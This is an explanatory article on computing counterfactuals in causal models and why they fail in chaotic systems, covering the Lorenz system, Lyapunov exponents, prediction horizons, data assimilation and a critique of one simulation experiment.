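# Counterfactual reasoning in chaotic and complex systems: when it fails and when it holds

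## What is a counterfactual, and what makes a system chaotic?

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in a particular case if some fact had been different. Suppose a student, Alice, has just passed her final exam. Would she have passed if she had not joined a study group the month before? *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails* (Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce counterfactual reasoning, which is common in everyday life and in science. Researchers have estimated, for instance, how many people would have died of Covid-19 at other rates of transmission. The factual run is the one course of events that takes place. The counterfactual run is the course of events computed for the changed case, and nobody can observe it.

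Some systems that follow fixed laws are chaotic, meaning that two almost identical states move apart exponentially, on average, until they have no more in common than two states picked at random. Computing a counterfactual means changing something and following the consequences forward, usually from a starting point we know only roughly, so chaos matters whenever the consequences take time to unfold.

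### Forecasts, interventions and counterfactuals

Alice's question is easy to confuse with a forecast. Before the exam, a teacher could use old records to estimate how likely a study group member is to pass, based on the share of past members who passed. A dean who wants to make study groups compulsory needs to know the effect of an intervention, which is a change made to one variable from outside while the others are left to respond. Those records may not show this, because diligent students may be the ones who join, in which case members would pass more often even if the groups were useless.

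The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged these questions in a hierarchy of three levels, the "ladder of causation", which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, describe as seeing, doing and imagining. The notation keeps them apart:

- P(y | x) is the probability of outcome y among cases where one sees x. This is the teacher's forecast.
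- P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when somebody sets X to x. This is the dean's question, and the answer is an interventional distribution, a spread of outcomes across many students.
- P(y_x | x′, y′) is the probability that the outcome would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and the outcome was y′. This is Alice's question.

A randomised trial can answer the dean's question but not Alice's, because she can't both join the group and stay away. According to *3 layer causal hierarchy*, a short note on the notation, one can compute expressions like hers only from structural equations or from known properties of such equations. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) notes more generally that each step up the ladder requires stricter assumptions. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) points out that questions about interventions typically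 concern the future, while counterfactual questions concern something that has already happened.

Balke and Pearl (1995), in *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models*, use taxation to illustrate the difference between seeing and doing. Governments have set tax rates in response to economic indicators and political pressure, so the correlation between tax rates and later outcomes mixes the effect of the tax with the effects of those conditions. The correlation can help an economist predict outcomes from an observed tax rate, but the economist can't read the effect of imposing a new tax straight off it.

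### Three steps for computing a counterfactual

A structural causal model is a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its causes and of noise variables, which stand for every influence the modeller has left out. Balke and Pearl give the local weather and the price of tea in China as examples of such influences. The equations are deterministic, so all the uncertainty is in a probability distribution over the noise variables.

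Here is a model of Alice's exam with two variables and invented numbers. X is the hours a week a student spends in the study group, Y is the exam score, and the pass mark is 45.

X = U₁

Y = 40 + 5X + U₂

The noise variable U₁ represents whatever leads a student to attend. U₂ represents everything else that affects the score, such as prior knowledge or a bad night's sleep. Across students, U₂ has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. Alice attended the group for 4 hours a week and scored 68. Pearl's procedure for finding what she would have scored without it has three steps.

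1. *Abduction* means inferring the noise variables from what one observed. Since 68 = 40 + 5 × 4 + U₂, Alice's U₂ was 8. She had 8 points in her favour that owed nothing to the group.
2. *Action* means changing the model to fit the supposition. The equation for X becomes X = 0, and the equation for Y stays as it was.
3. *Prediction* means solving the changed model with the inferred noise. The score is 40 + 0 + 8 = 48, so Alice would still have passed, narrowly.

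Suppose the dean bans study groups. Setting X to 0 for everyone, with no evidence about any individual, gives an average score of 40, and about 31% of students pass if the noise follows a bell curve. Alice's answer is different because of those 8 points from the abduction step. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) explains that the procedure gives the effect of an intervention if abduction is left out, and an ordinary inference from observed facts if action is left out.

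The counterfactual history keeps Alice's luck the same. Holding this noise fixed makes the comparison informative, because the two runs then differ only by the supposed change and its consequences. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) describes this as sharing the background conditions between the factual and the counterfactual world, and quotes Pearl's requirement that the supposition should hold "with minimal change of mechanisms".

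Even when the equations are exactly right, a counterfactual may have only a probable answer, because the evidence can fit more than one setting of the noise. Balke and Pearl give the example of a firing squad in which a captain signals either to shoot or to release a prisoner. Bob, one of several riflemen, normally fires only on the signal to shoot. Suppose Bob fired and the prisoner died. In the abduction step, we infer that the captain signalled to shoot. In the action step, we stop Bob from firing. In the prediction step, we find that the prisoner still dies, because the other riflemen also obeyed the signal. Balke and Pearl then consider a case in which the captain signalled release but the prisoner died anyway. Bob may have fired by accident, in which case the prisoner would have lived had Bob not fired. Or the prisoner may have died of fright, in which case Bob made no difference. If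 the accident is three times as likely as the fright, and other explanations can be ignored, the probability that the prisoner would have lived had Bob not fired is 75%.

In 1973, the philosopher David Lewis framed the same question in terms of possible worlds. On his account, "Alice would have passed without the group" is true if she passes in the worlds most like ours among those where she never joined. Pearl compares the two accounts and prefers his own structural one. Philosophers still dispute whether such counterfactuals are true at all when the outcome is far from the change.

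### The Lorenz system

The exam model has two equations, each solved once. A weather pattern or an epidemic passes through thousands of states. We can write such a process as a structural causal model by giving each time step its own copy of the variables, as Aalaila and colleagues do. The state at each step is then a function of the previous state and new noise. Any error in the abduction step enters at the beginning and passes through every later equation, shrinking in some systems and growing in chaotic ones.

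The standard example is a set of three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a drastically simplified model of air circulating over a warm surface:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = 28x − y − xz

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Here x measures how fast the air circulates, and y and z describe how the temperature varies across and up the layer. The left-hand sides are rates of change, so the equations give the direction and speed of the state's motion at any point (x, y, z). The equations contain no noise, so two runs that agree exactly at one moment agree from then on.

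From almost any starting state, the Lorenz system soon settles into a bounded region shaped like a pair of wings. It circles one wing for a while, then crosses to the other, with no regular pattern to the crossings. This region is the system's attractor, the set of states it ends up in over the long run. The attractor of a non-chaotic system may be a single point or a closed loop. The Lorenz attractor is much more complicated, with infinitely fine layers and no volume.

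Magri, Novoa and Özalp (2026), in *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data*, show two runs of the system, one from the state (20, 1, 10) and one from (20.1, 1, 10). The curves lie on top of each other at first and later bear no relation to each other. The number that captures how fast this happens is the Lyapunov exponent, written λ, the average exponential rate at which two nearby states separate. If their distance at the start is δ, then after a time t it is roughly

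distance ≈ δ·e^(λt)

A negative exponent means that small differences fade and the system comes to rest. An exponent of zero is typical of a system that repeats itself, and a positive exponent indicates chaos.

One can measure the exponent λ by letting a simulation settle onto its attractor, copying the state with a tiny change, running both copies and plotting the logarithm of the distance between them over time. The slope of the straight part of the plot is λ. Magri and colleagues get 0.929 for the Lorenz system from ten such pairs and 0.905 by a more careful method. *Structural Distinction in ODE and PDE Chaos* (2026) reports 0.906 ± 0.001, with the system's parameter of 8/3 replaced by 2.66. At that rate, an error grows by a factor of about 2.5 in each unit of time and doubles in about 0.77 units.

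A three-variable system has three Lyapunov exponents, one for each independent direction in which two states can differ, and "the" Lyapunov exponent is the largest. Magri and colleagues find that one of the other two is very close to zero, for differences along the direction of travel, and the other is about −14.6. Differences in that last direction vanish almost at once, which is why the states collapse onto a thin attractor even as they separate along it.

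### The prediction horizon

Suppose one knows the starting state to within δ and can put up with an error of at most Δ. The prediction runs out when the error has grown from δ to Δ, that is, when δ·e^(λt) = Δ. Dividing by δ and taking logarithms gives

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

When Δ is the size of the system's normal variation, this time is the prediction horizon. In the Lorenz system, x swings between roughly −20 and 20, so a prediction of x with an error of 10 has very little value. If Δ is 10 and the initial error δ is 0.0001, the ratio Δ/δ is 100,000, and its natural logarithm is about 11.5. Dividing by λ = 0.905 gives a horizon of about 12.7 time units.

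The prediction horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision. Each tenfold improvement in measuring the starting state extends the horizon by the same ln(10)/0.905, or about 2.5 time units. Even a measurement a million times more precise, accurate to one ten-billionth of a unit, extends the horizon to only about 28 time units.

Researchers often use a cruder rule. *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025) describes it as the convention that useful predictions last no more than two or three Lyapunov times, where the Lyapunov time is 1/λ, about 1.1 units for the Lorenz system. An error grows by a factor of about 7 in two Lyapunov times and about 20 in three. The rule therefore suits someone whose initial error is already a noticeable fraction of the error they can tolerate, but it is far too pessimistic for someone who starts with an error of 0.0001.

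Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues derive the formula in *Predictability* but call it too naive for realistic systems, partly because λ is an average over an infinitely long run. Over shorter stretches, the rate at which errors grow depends on where the system is. Werndl (2009), in *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?*, stresses that errors shrink for a time on parts of the Lorenz attractor. For the usual parameters, the horizon varies only modestly across starting states. With the error and tolerance that Boffetta and colleagues chose, it averaged 10.84 time units, with a standard deviation of about 1.8. When they replaced the 28 in the second equation with 166.3, the average fell to 8.2 and the standard deviation rose to about 4.4, with a long tail of starting states that stayed predictable much longer than the formula would suggest.

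A second limit is that λ describes infinitesimally small errors, while real errors are finite. In the atmosphere, small-scale convection causes the fastest error growth and makes the Lyapunov exponent large. Forecasters can still predict large-scale weather for about ten days.

### Mixing

Past the horizon, we can no longer say where the system is. If the system is mixing, then after enough time, knowing where it started doesn't even shift the odds of where it is now. Werndl explains mixing with a drop of ink in a glass of water. The ink starts in one place and stretches into threads, which fold and thin until every spoonful of water holds the same share of ink, wherever the drop went in.

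For the mathematical version, let A be a region of starting states and B a region one cares about later, and let ν(B) be the fraction of time that the system spends in B over the long run. Write Φₜ(A) for the set that A has turned into after time t. The system is mixing if, for every choice of A and B,

ν(Φₜ(A) ∩ B) → ν(A)·ν(B) as t grows.

Dividing both sides by ν(A) makes the left side the share of runs starting in A that are in B at time t. As t grows, this share tends to ν(B), which does not depend on A. In the Lorenz system, for instance, x is positive half the time, by symmetry. However small the region known to contain the starting state, the probability that x is positive far enough in the future is practically one half. Luzzatto, Melbourne and Paccaut proved in *The Lorenz attractor is mixing* that the system has this property, building on earlier work that established the attractor's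 existence and its positive Lyapunov exponent. Their proof did not establish how fast the mixing happens.

Werndl goes further and proposes defining chaos as mixing. In her view, the unpredictability peculiar to chaotic systems is that events far enough in the past are, for practical purposes, irrelevant to the probability of any later event. Her definition differs slightly from the usual test, which is a positive Lyapunov exponent, because a mixing system need not have one. The Lorenz system is mixing and has a positive Lyapunov exponent, so it is chaotic under either definition.

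Almost any starting state, followed for long enough, gives the same long-run fraction ν(B). Magri and colleagues describe an everyday example from simulations of turbulent fluids. If you run the same code from the same starting state on a different number of processors, the flow at any given moment soon looks completely different, but its statistics should be equivalent.

### Chaos, randomness and complexity

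Chaotic behaviour can look exactly like chance even though every step is fixed. One example is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops the whole part, and repeats. In binary, each doubling moves the number along by one digit, so noting at each step whether the number is above or below one half gives the digits of the starting number in order. Boffetta and colleagues remark that, for almost every starting number, nobody could in practice tell such a sequence from a series of coin tosses. But running the rule again from the same number gives the same digits, whereas a genuinely random process would give a new series each time unless its noise were held fixed. A counterfactual question about a chaotic system is therefore well defined within the model, but the answer can't be computed from approximate knowledge.

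Growing errors aren't enough for chaos either. In a savings account with a fixed interest rate, the balance and any error in the opening balance both grow exponentially, but the balance never returns to an earlier value. Werndl classes such systems as clearly non-chaotic. In the Lorenz system, by contrast, nearby states repeatedly separate and fold back over one another on the attractor.

Complexity, in the sense of having many interacting parts, is different from chaos. A system of three equations can be chaotic. A thousand weights joined in a row by ideal springs are not chaotic, because their motion is a sum of regular vibrations and a small error in the starting positions stays small. Having many parts creates other difficulties, such as the amount of data needed to describe a single state, or interference, where treating one unit changes the outcomes of others.

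A system can also be chaotic in one part and orderly in another. Boffetta and colleagues consider an asteroid that moves chaotically among planets and tugs on them very slightly. The whole system has a positive Lyapunov exponent, so the simple formula would give the planets as short a horizon as the asteroid. In a toy model of this situation, they find that the horizon for the regular part grows with the inverse square of the coupling strength, so halving the coupling makes that part predictable for four times as long.

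## Why can a model explain what happened yet fail on what would have happened?

When a model tracks a chaotic system well, it is largely because new measurements keep correcting its estimate of the system's state. The error in that estimate grows as the model runs forward, and each new measurement reduces it. A counterfactual run can't be measured, so after the supposed change there is nothing to correct the model, and errors in its starting state and those added along the way compound.

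Suppose errors double between observations, and each observation removes three quarters of the current error but adds a small error of its own. An error of 1 grows to 2 before the next observation cuts it to 0.5. The observation after that leaves 0.25, and eventually only the errors added by recent observations remain. Without observations, the same error reaches 1,024 after ten doublings.

### How observations hold the factual run in place

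Carrassi, Ghil and colleagues (2007), in *Data assimilation as a nonlinear dynamical systems problem*, measured this effect in a 40-variable model of a weather quantity around a circle of latitude. Without observations, the model had a largest Lyapunov exponent of 0.336 per day, so errors doubled in about two days. They then added one noisy observation every three hours, taken wherever errors were growing fastest. The model's equations had not changed, but combined with the observations they formed a system that was no longer chaotic. Its largest exponent was −0.283 per day, and the error settled at 1.4% of the system's natural variability.

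If errors grow by a factor Λ between observations along a single unstable direction, the correction at each observation must remove more than 1 − 1/Λ of the error in that direction. Carrassi and colleagues prove a version of this rule and test it on the Lorenz system near the point x = y = z = 0, where errors grow by a factor of 3.26 in a tenth of a time unit, so each correction must remove at least 69% of the error. The error grew exponentially when the correction was slightly below this threshold and died away when it was slightly above.

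A few measurements can be enough to estimate a chaotic system's state, even when most of it is unobserved. Law, Shukla and Stuart (2012), in *Analysis of the 3DVAR Filter for the Partially Observed Lorenz '63 Model*, studied a Lorenz system in which only x is measured, with noise. They proved that a simple method of combining model and data recovers from a large initial error in all three variables and ends up about as accurate as the measurements. This requires frequent observations and enough weight on the data. In a model with 15,000 variables, Carrassi and colleagues found that observing just under a third of the area left an error of 32% of natural variability. Adding one observation in a well-chosen place, and using it to correct the estimate only along its unstable direction, reduced the error to 6%.

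A close fit to the factual run therefore shows that the observations are good enough to keep the model close to the system. It is weak evidence of how long the model could follow the system without observations, as it must in a counterfactual.

### The experiment by Aalaila and colleagues

Aalaila and colleagues tested counterfactuals on simulated data, where they knew the true states and the true equations. They used the Lorenz system, the Rössler system (another chaotic system with three variables) and logistic growth, in which a population rises quickly at first and then levels off at the capacity of its environment. Each simulation followed two equations:

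Xₜ = F(Xₜ₋₁, θ) + Uₜ

Yₜ = HXₜ + Wₜ

Here Xₜ is the hidden state at step t, F moves the state forward by 0.05 time units, and θ is the set of parameters, such as 10, 28 and 8/3 in the Lorenz system. Uₜ is process noise, which disturbs the system itself. Yₜ is the observation, H is a fixed matrix that describes how the instruments measure the state, and Wₜ is measurement noise.

The states and parameters were then treated as unknown and estimated from the observations with a nested particle filter. A particle filter carries many guesses about the state forward in time, gives more weight to those that match each new observation, and discards unlikely ones. The nested version also does this for the parameters. The filter used 200 guesses for the parameters and, for each, 200 for the state. A backward pass, called smoothing, then adjusted the weights at each step using later observations.

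For the abduction step, they computed the noise under each guess as what the equation left unexplained, Uₜ = Xₜ − F(Xₜ₋₁, θ), and averaged the results into a mean and a variance for every time step. For the counterfactual, they added 0.0001 to the first coordinate of the starting state, which was (1, 1, 1) in the Lorenz system. They then drew noise from the inferred distributions and ran the equations forward with the true parameters, with the estimated parameters, and with parameters drawn at random from the filter's range of plausible values.

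The authors tried four noise settings. According to the labels in the paper's appendix, the variances of the process noise and the observation noise were 0.01 and 4, 0.01 and 9, 1 and 2, and 4 and 1. They compared the generated runs with a reference path computed from the changed starting state. In the Lorenz system, the runs left the reference path at roughly these points:

| Parameters in the counterfactual run | Step at which divergence appears | Time units |
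|---|---|---|
| True values | 500 | 25 |
| Estimated values | 300 | 15 |
| Random draws from the plausible range | 10 | 0.5 |

The estimated factual run, meanwhile, stayed close to the truth. Results for the Rössler system were similar. In logistic growth, the counterfactual runs stayed near the reference path, with more spread for randomly drawn parameters. Aalaila and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals can become severely unreliable in chaotic systems even for someone who knows the form of the equations and has a complete but noisy record.

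### Problems with the comparison

Aalaila and colleagues computed the reference path from the equations without process noise, while the generated runs include the inferred noise at every step. In Pearl's procedure, the counterfactual run should keep the noise that occurred in the factual run. A method that recovered every noise value and parameter exactly would therefore compute the right counterfactual but still score badly, because the reference path shows what would have happened from the changed start without any noise.

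The noise is large enough for this to matter. At the smallest process variance, 0.01, the typical disturbance at each step is 0.1, a thousand times the change to the starting state. At the Lorenz system's average rate of error growth, one such disturbance becomes an error of 10 within about 5 time units.

The reference path and the generated runs both start from the changed state, so the results would probably have been much the same without the change of 0.0001. The paper attributes the divergence near step 500 to slight differences in initial conditions, but the paths it compares have the same initial condition. The data were simulated, so the true noise values were available, and rerunning the simulation from the changed start with the same noise would have given a better reference.

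They also drew the noise for each step separately, which causes a different problem because it loses the connection between one step's noise and the next. Suppose a system doubles its state at each step and adds noise, and we know that it started at 1 and reached 4.5 two steps later. The state in between is uncertain. If it was 2.4, the noise was 0.4 and then −0.3. If it was 2.2, the noise was 0.2 and then 0.1. Both pairs lead to 4.5. But drawing the two values separately may combine 0.4 with 0.1, which leads to 4.9, and in a chaotic system that error keeps growing.

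*Backward Smoothing versus Fixed-Lag Smoothing in Particle Filters* (Kitagawa, 2026) distinguishes marginal smoothing, which gives a separate distribution for the state at each step, from backward simulation, which generates complete paths. Marginal smoothing typically gives the more precise average for any single step, so it suits questions about where the system was at a given moment. A replay needs a whole path, which backward simulation provides.

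*On the use of backward simulation in particle Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2011) describes how to draw such a path. The method picks a guess for the final state according to its weight. It then steps back in time, at each step favouring guesses that have a high weight and are likely, under the equations, to lead to the state just chosen, until it reaches the beginning. The computation for one path grows only in proportion to the number of guesses, so it would not have been a serious obstacle with 200 guesses for the state. *Particle Learning and Smoothing* (2010) extends the idea to draw the parameters together with the path.

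The step numbers in the table also need caution. At the average rate of error growth, noise of 0.1 should have separated the Lorenz runs from a noise-free path after about 100 steps of 0.05, but the runs with the true parameters stayed close to it until about step 500. Errors grow slowly in some parts of the attractor, which may explain the delay, or the step length may differ from the stated one. The divergence near step 10 must come mostly from the random parameter values rather than from chaos, since errors grow on average by a factor of only 1.6 over 10 steps. They grow faster near this starting state, but the runs with the true parameters began there too and did not separate for another 490 steps.

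Some details of the set-up are also uncertain. The text and the summary table give different ranges for the initial parameter guesses. For logistic growth, the text gives a growth rate of 0.5 and a capacity of 100, while the table gives 3.9 and 1. The starting population of 10 fits the values in the text. The printed formula for the backward pass lacks the denominator in Kitagawa's version, but this may only be a misprint.

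The paper measured how far individual runs strayed from a single path. It did not test whether averages over many runs were accurate, and some averages can be accurate even when every individual run is wrong.

Error growth alone is still enough to show that a model's factual fit can stay good while its counterfactual fails. This experiment is weak evidence about how soon the counterfactual fails, because the noise-free reference and the separate draws can both make the failure look earlier and more severe than it has to be.

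### What joint inference of the noise saves

How long would a counterfactual last if one inferred the noise values together, as parts of one path? A result in Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, a study of whether language models can do the abduction step, is a convenient place to start. When an outcome is a function of the input plus noise, one can find the counterfactual without ever writing the noise down:

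counterfactual outcome = observed outcome + f(changed input) − f(actual input)

For Alice's exam, this gives 68 + 40 − 60 = 48, as before.

In a process with many steps, the same rule applies at each of them. Write x̂ₜ for the estimated factual state and d̂ₜ for the estimated gap between the counterfactual run and the factual one. The counterfactual state is x̂ₜ + d̂ₜ, and the gap follows its own equation:

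d̂ₜ = f(x̂ₜ₋₁ + d̂ₜ₋₁) − f(x̂ₜ₋₁)

The error in the counterfactual state now has two parts. One is the error in x̂ₜ, which the observations keep small. The other is the error in the gap, and only this part can compound.

A one-line chaotic system shows how fast it does so. Let f(x) = 4x(1 − x), with x between 0 and 1 and noise too small to push it outside that range. Despite a similar formula, this rule behaves nothing like the logistic growth in the experiment. Its Lyapunov exponent is ln 2, so small errors double at each step on average. Multiplying out gives

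f(x + d) − f(x) = 4d(1 − 2x − d)

If the estimated state is wrong by e, we use x + e in place of x, and the right-hand side becomes 4d(1 − 2x − 2e − d), which differs from the correct value by −8ed. Each step therefore adds an error proportional to the product of the estimation error and the gap. This added error is tiny when both are small. With e = 0.001 and d = 0.0001, its size is 0.0000008.

When noise values are drawn separately, each is wrong by an amount of the order of e, whatever the size of the change. The errors in jointly inferred noise are just as large, but they cancel, and drawing the values separately destroys this cancellation. If the estimated state at one step is too high by e, the jointly inferred noise for that step is also too high by e, and the noise for the next step contains a term that removes the effect of the error.

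With separate draws, an error of 0.001 that doubles every step reaches 1, the full width of the system's range, after about 10 steps, because 0.001 × 2¹⁰ ≈ 1.

With joint inference, the gap starts at 0.0001 and grows to 0.0001 × 2ˢ after s steps. The error added at that point is 8 × 0.001 × 0.0001 × 2ˢ, and it doubles at each of the n − s − 1 steps that remain. By step n it reaches 0.0000004 × 2ⁿ, whatever the value of s. Since each of the n steps contributes this amount, the total is at most about 0.0000004 × n × 2ⁿ.

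| Step | Gap between the two runs | Error, noise drawn separately | Error, noise inferred jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.00006 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.004 |
| 13 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |

At about step 13 the gap has grown as large as the system allows, and the formula for it stops applying. The error is then about 0.04 and keeps doubling, so it reaches 1 after another four or five steps, and the counterfactual fails at around step 17, compared with step 10 for separate draws. The failure could easily come a few steps earlier or later, because errors don't double evenly and the contributions can have opposite signs.

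The seven extra steps matter because they let one follow the effect of the change as it grows from almost nothing to full size. With separate draws, from the start the error is ten times as large as the gap, so the computation can't show the effect at any step. With joint inference, the error is only about 4% of the gap at step 10 and 5% at step 13.

The saving depends on the change being small. If the supposed change is 0.1, the two runs separate completely within three or four steps, and joint inference provides almost no benefit. A more precise estimate of the factual run helps in either case, but each halving of e adds only about one step.

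### Wrong parameters

Inferred noise can hide an error in the parameters. Suppose someone estimates the 28 in the Lorenz system's second equation as 28.01. Where x is 10, the wrong value adds 0.1 to the rate of change of y, which moves y by about 0.005 in one step of 0.05 time units. The abduction step chooses whatever noise makes the equation match the estimated states, so the noise includes an extra −0.005 that cancels the error exactly, and the factual run looks perfect.

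The errors still nearly cancel in the counterfactual run if one uses the same wrong parameter throughout. When x is 10.0001 instead of 10, the parameter error moves y by 0.00500005 and the noise still removes 0.005, leaving an error of 0.00000005. Like errors in the state, the parameter error affects the result only in proportion to the gap between the two runs.

Aalaila and colleagues used different parameters to infer the noise and to run the counterfactual. They inferred the noise under 200 guesses for the parameters, averaged the results, and then ran the counterfactual with the true values, the estimated values or a new random draw. Any mismatch brings back the full error. If the noise was inferred with 28.01 and the counterfactual run uses 28.02, y is off by about 0.005 after one step. At the average rate of growth, that error reaches 10 in about 8.4 time units, or 168 steps. Even using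 the true parameters can make the counterfactual less accurate, since the inferred noise may contain corrections for errors in the guessed ones.

Using the same parameters throughout delays the failure but doesn't prevent it. Once the counterfactual run has moved to another part of the attractor, x may be −10 where it was 10 in the factual run. The parameter error then pushes y down by 0.005. The noise still includes the correction for the factual run, so it pushes y down by another 0.005 instead of cancelling the error. The noise can hide errors in the form of the equations in the same way.

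Larger parameter errors can change the kind of behaviour a model produces. According to Aalaila and colleagues, the Lorenz system is chaotic when the parameter in its second equation is above about 24.74, and both of their stated ranges for the initial guesses extend below that value. A counterfactual run with the parameter at 20 would settle to a constant state, while the real system would keep moving from one wing to the other.

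### Replaying the run with no change

We can detect some of these problems by running the counterfactual procedure with nothing changed and checking whether it returns the factual run. Setting a variable to the value it already had should leave everything else as it was, a property of counterfactuals known as composition. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) turned this property into a score for programs that generate counterfactual images, such as the same face at a different age. The score measures how far an image drifts from the original when the program is applied with no change, once or several times in a row. Computing it doesn't require knowing the true mechanism, as *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) points out.

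For a process in time, the useful result is the step at which the replay leaves the estimated factual run. If the replay leaves it at step 10 with no change, the procedure can't be trusted to follow an individual counterfactual run past step 10 either. The test would have been easy to add to the Lorenz experiment, and would have separated the error due to the method of drawing noise from the error due to asking a counterfactual question. In a chaotic system, a replay will generally fail the test if it draws noise step by step or uses different parameters.

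Rounding error alone can also ruin a replay. Computers usually keep about 16 significant digits, so in a system where errors double at each step, a replay fails after about 50 steps. Computing the gap d̂ₜ directly and adding it to the stored factual run avoids this, because a gap of exactly zero stays zero.

Passing the test proves much less than failing it. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) warns that a good score on composition and similar measures is no evidence that a counterfactual is causally valid. In Alice's exam, suppose a bad model credits each weekly hour in the study group with 15 points when the true figure is 5. The model predicts 40 + 60 = 100 for her 4 hours, so abduction gives a noise value of −32. Replaying the exam with 4 hours returns her actual score of 68, but replaying it with no study group gives 8, when the right answer is 48. Any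 equation with additive noise passes the test, however wrong it is, if the noise is inferred from that same equation, so the test can catch mistakes in the calculation but not a wrong equation.

### Systems in which errors die out

In a contracting system, nearby states move closer together, so the counterfactual run doesn't need observations to stay accurate. Suppose errors halve at each step and each step adds a new error of at most 0.001. The total error can't exceed 0.001 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 0.002, however long the run. Even the crude method of drawing noise separately adds little error.

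Logistic growth behaves like this near its capacity, which explains the good results in the experiment. Aalaila and colleagues raised the starting population from 10 to 20, a much larger change than in the chaotic systems. Without noise, and with the growth rate of 0.5 and capacity of 100 given in the text, the gap between the two populations widens to 20 at about step 70, then shrinks to about 0.02 by step 400 as both approach 100. A wrong parameter also does limited harm. If the capacity is estimated as 101, the predicted population ends up too high by 1, and the error grows no further.

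This counterfactual is easy partly because the effect of the change disappears along with the errors. If the population had started at 20, we could predict that it would be about 100 at step 400 with hardly any knowledge of the noise or the factual run.

Contraction helps less when it is weak. If errors shrink by only 1% at each step, and each step adds a new error of 0.001, the total can reach 0.1. *Data assimilation for chaotic dynamics* (2020) describes the same difficulty in systems with process noise, where errors in weakly stable directions stay bounded but, without observations to control them, can still grow too large for a useful estimate of the state.

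## Can better measurements and models remove the limit?

In ordinary chaos, better measurements always extend the prediction horizon, if only slowly, so with enough precision we could in principle compute a counterfactual as far ahead as we liked. In a fluid that moves on many scales, such as the atmosphere, there may be a time beyond which no amount of precision helps. Measuring the starting state more precisely also doesn't correct a model whose equations have the wrong form.

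### Flows with many scales

A weather system a thousand kilometres across contains storms, which contain clouds, which contain eddies as small as a few millimetres. Errors grow faster in small eddies because small eddies change faster, and these errors then spread to larger eddies. In 1969, Lorenz used a simplified model of turbulence to argue that errors spread upward so quickly that even the largest weather patterns become unpredictable within about two weeks, as Selz and Craig (2026) recount in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* According to Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014), in *The real butterfly effect*, this is what Lorenz meant by the butterfly effect, rather than the sensitivity to initial conditions of a system with only a few variables.

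A sum with invented numbers explains how the horizon can stay finite. Suppose the last doubling of the error before a forecast becomes useless takes 6 days. In ordinary chaos, every earlier doubling also takes 6 days, so halving the initial error always adds 6 days to the horizon. In a flow with many scales, smaller errors double faster. If each doubling takes half as long as the one after it, the horizon can never exceed

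6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 days

| Doublings before the forecast is useless | Horizon in ordinary chaos (days) | Horizon with many scales (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 9 |
| 4 | 24 | 11.25 |
| 10 | 60 | 11.99 |
| 20 | 120 | 12.00 |

Turbulence theory gives a rough physical version of this sum. In three-dimensional turbulence, the time an eddy takes to turn over is proportional to its size to the power 2/3, so an eddy half as large turns over in 0.63 of the time. Suppose errors in eddies of one size take about one turnover time to spoil the eddies twice as large. If the largest eddies turn over in a time τ, an error that starts in infinitely small eddies spoils the largest ones after

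τ(1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) ≈ 2.7τ

The sum converges only because the turnover times shrink, and that depends on how the flow's energy is divided among scales. The 2/3 power holds where the energy at wavenumber k (the number of waves in a given distance) falls off as k^(−5/3). If it falls off as k^(−3), eddies of all sizes turn over equally fast, and each halving of the size of the smallest error extends the forecast by the same amount of time, as in ordinary chaos. Selz and Craig note that the observed atmosphere changes from k^(−3) at larger scales to k^(−5/3) at smaller ones, with the transition at around 400 km, so a finite limit would have to come from the smaller scales.

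Palmer and colleagues explain that it is an open question whether the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion, have such a limit. Viscosity also smooths out the smallest eddies, so the sum can't go on forever. Palmer and colleagues conclude from simulations and operational forecasts that the effect exists for errors that are small compared with weather systems but large compared with the scale at which viscosity takes over. Even for these errors, it occurs only in some states of the atmosphere.

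In *Butterfly effects* (2024), a letter to *Physics Today*, Pielke, Shen and Zeng objected that friction between molecules would damp out the air motion from a butterfly's flap long before it could cause a tornado. Palmer (2024) replied that their model was only heuristic, and cited work suggesting that even the motions of individual molecules may affect large-scale flow within a finite time. The dispute matters little to forecasters in practice, because their errors are far larger than the disturbance a butterfly makes.

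Selz and Craig measured the effect in ICON, a conventional weather model that solves the equations of fluid motion. They started five runs that differed by a thousandth of the current uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere. On a grid fine enough to represent individual storm clouds, the variance of the winds across the runs grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, so a typical difference in wind speed grew about 300-fold. Differences as large as the current uncertainty take about a day to double.

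They then varied the initial uncertainty in coarser versions of the model. Each reduction lengthened the horizon by a steady amount until the uncertainty fell to about 10% of today's level. Below that, the gains shrank, and the horizon levelled off at about 12 to 13 days. A forecast counted as lost when the variance of the winds reached a quarter of its maximum. Forecasters can therefore still gain from better measurements. At a doubling time of one day, a tenfold reduction in error adds about three days, but another tenfold reduction would add less.

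### Errors in the form of the equations

Laplace's demon is an imaginary being that knows the exact state of the universe and its laws, and can compute everything that follows. *Laplace's demon and the adventures of his apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) compares someone who lacks only the exact state with someone whose equations are also slightly wrong. With the right equations, one can run an ensemble, meaning many runs from slightly different starting states, and use it to give probabilities instead of a single prediction. Frigg and colleagues argue that this fails when the equations are wrong, because every run shares the same mistake and the probabilities can therefore be wrong too.

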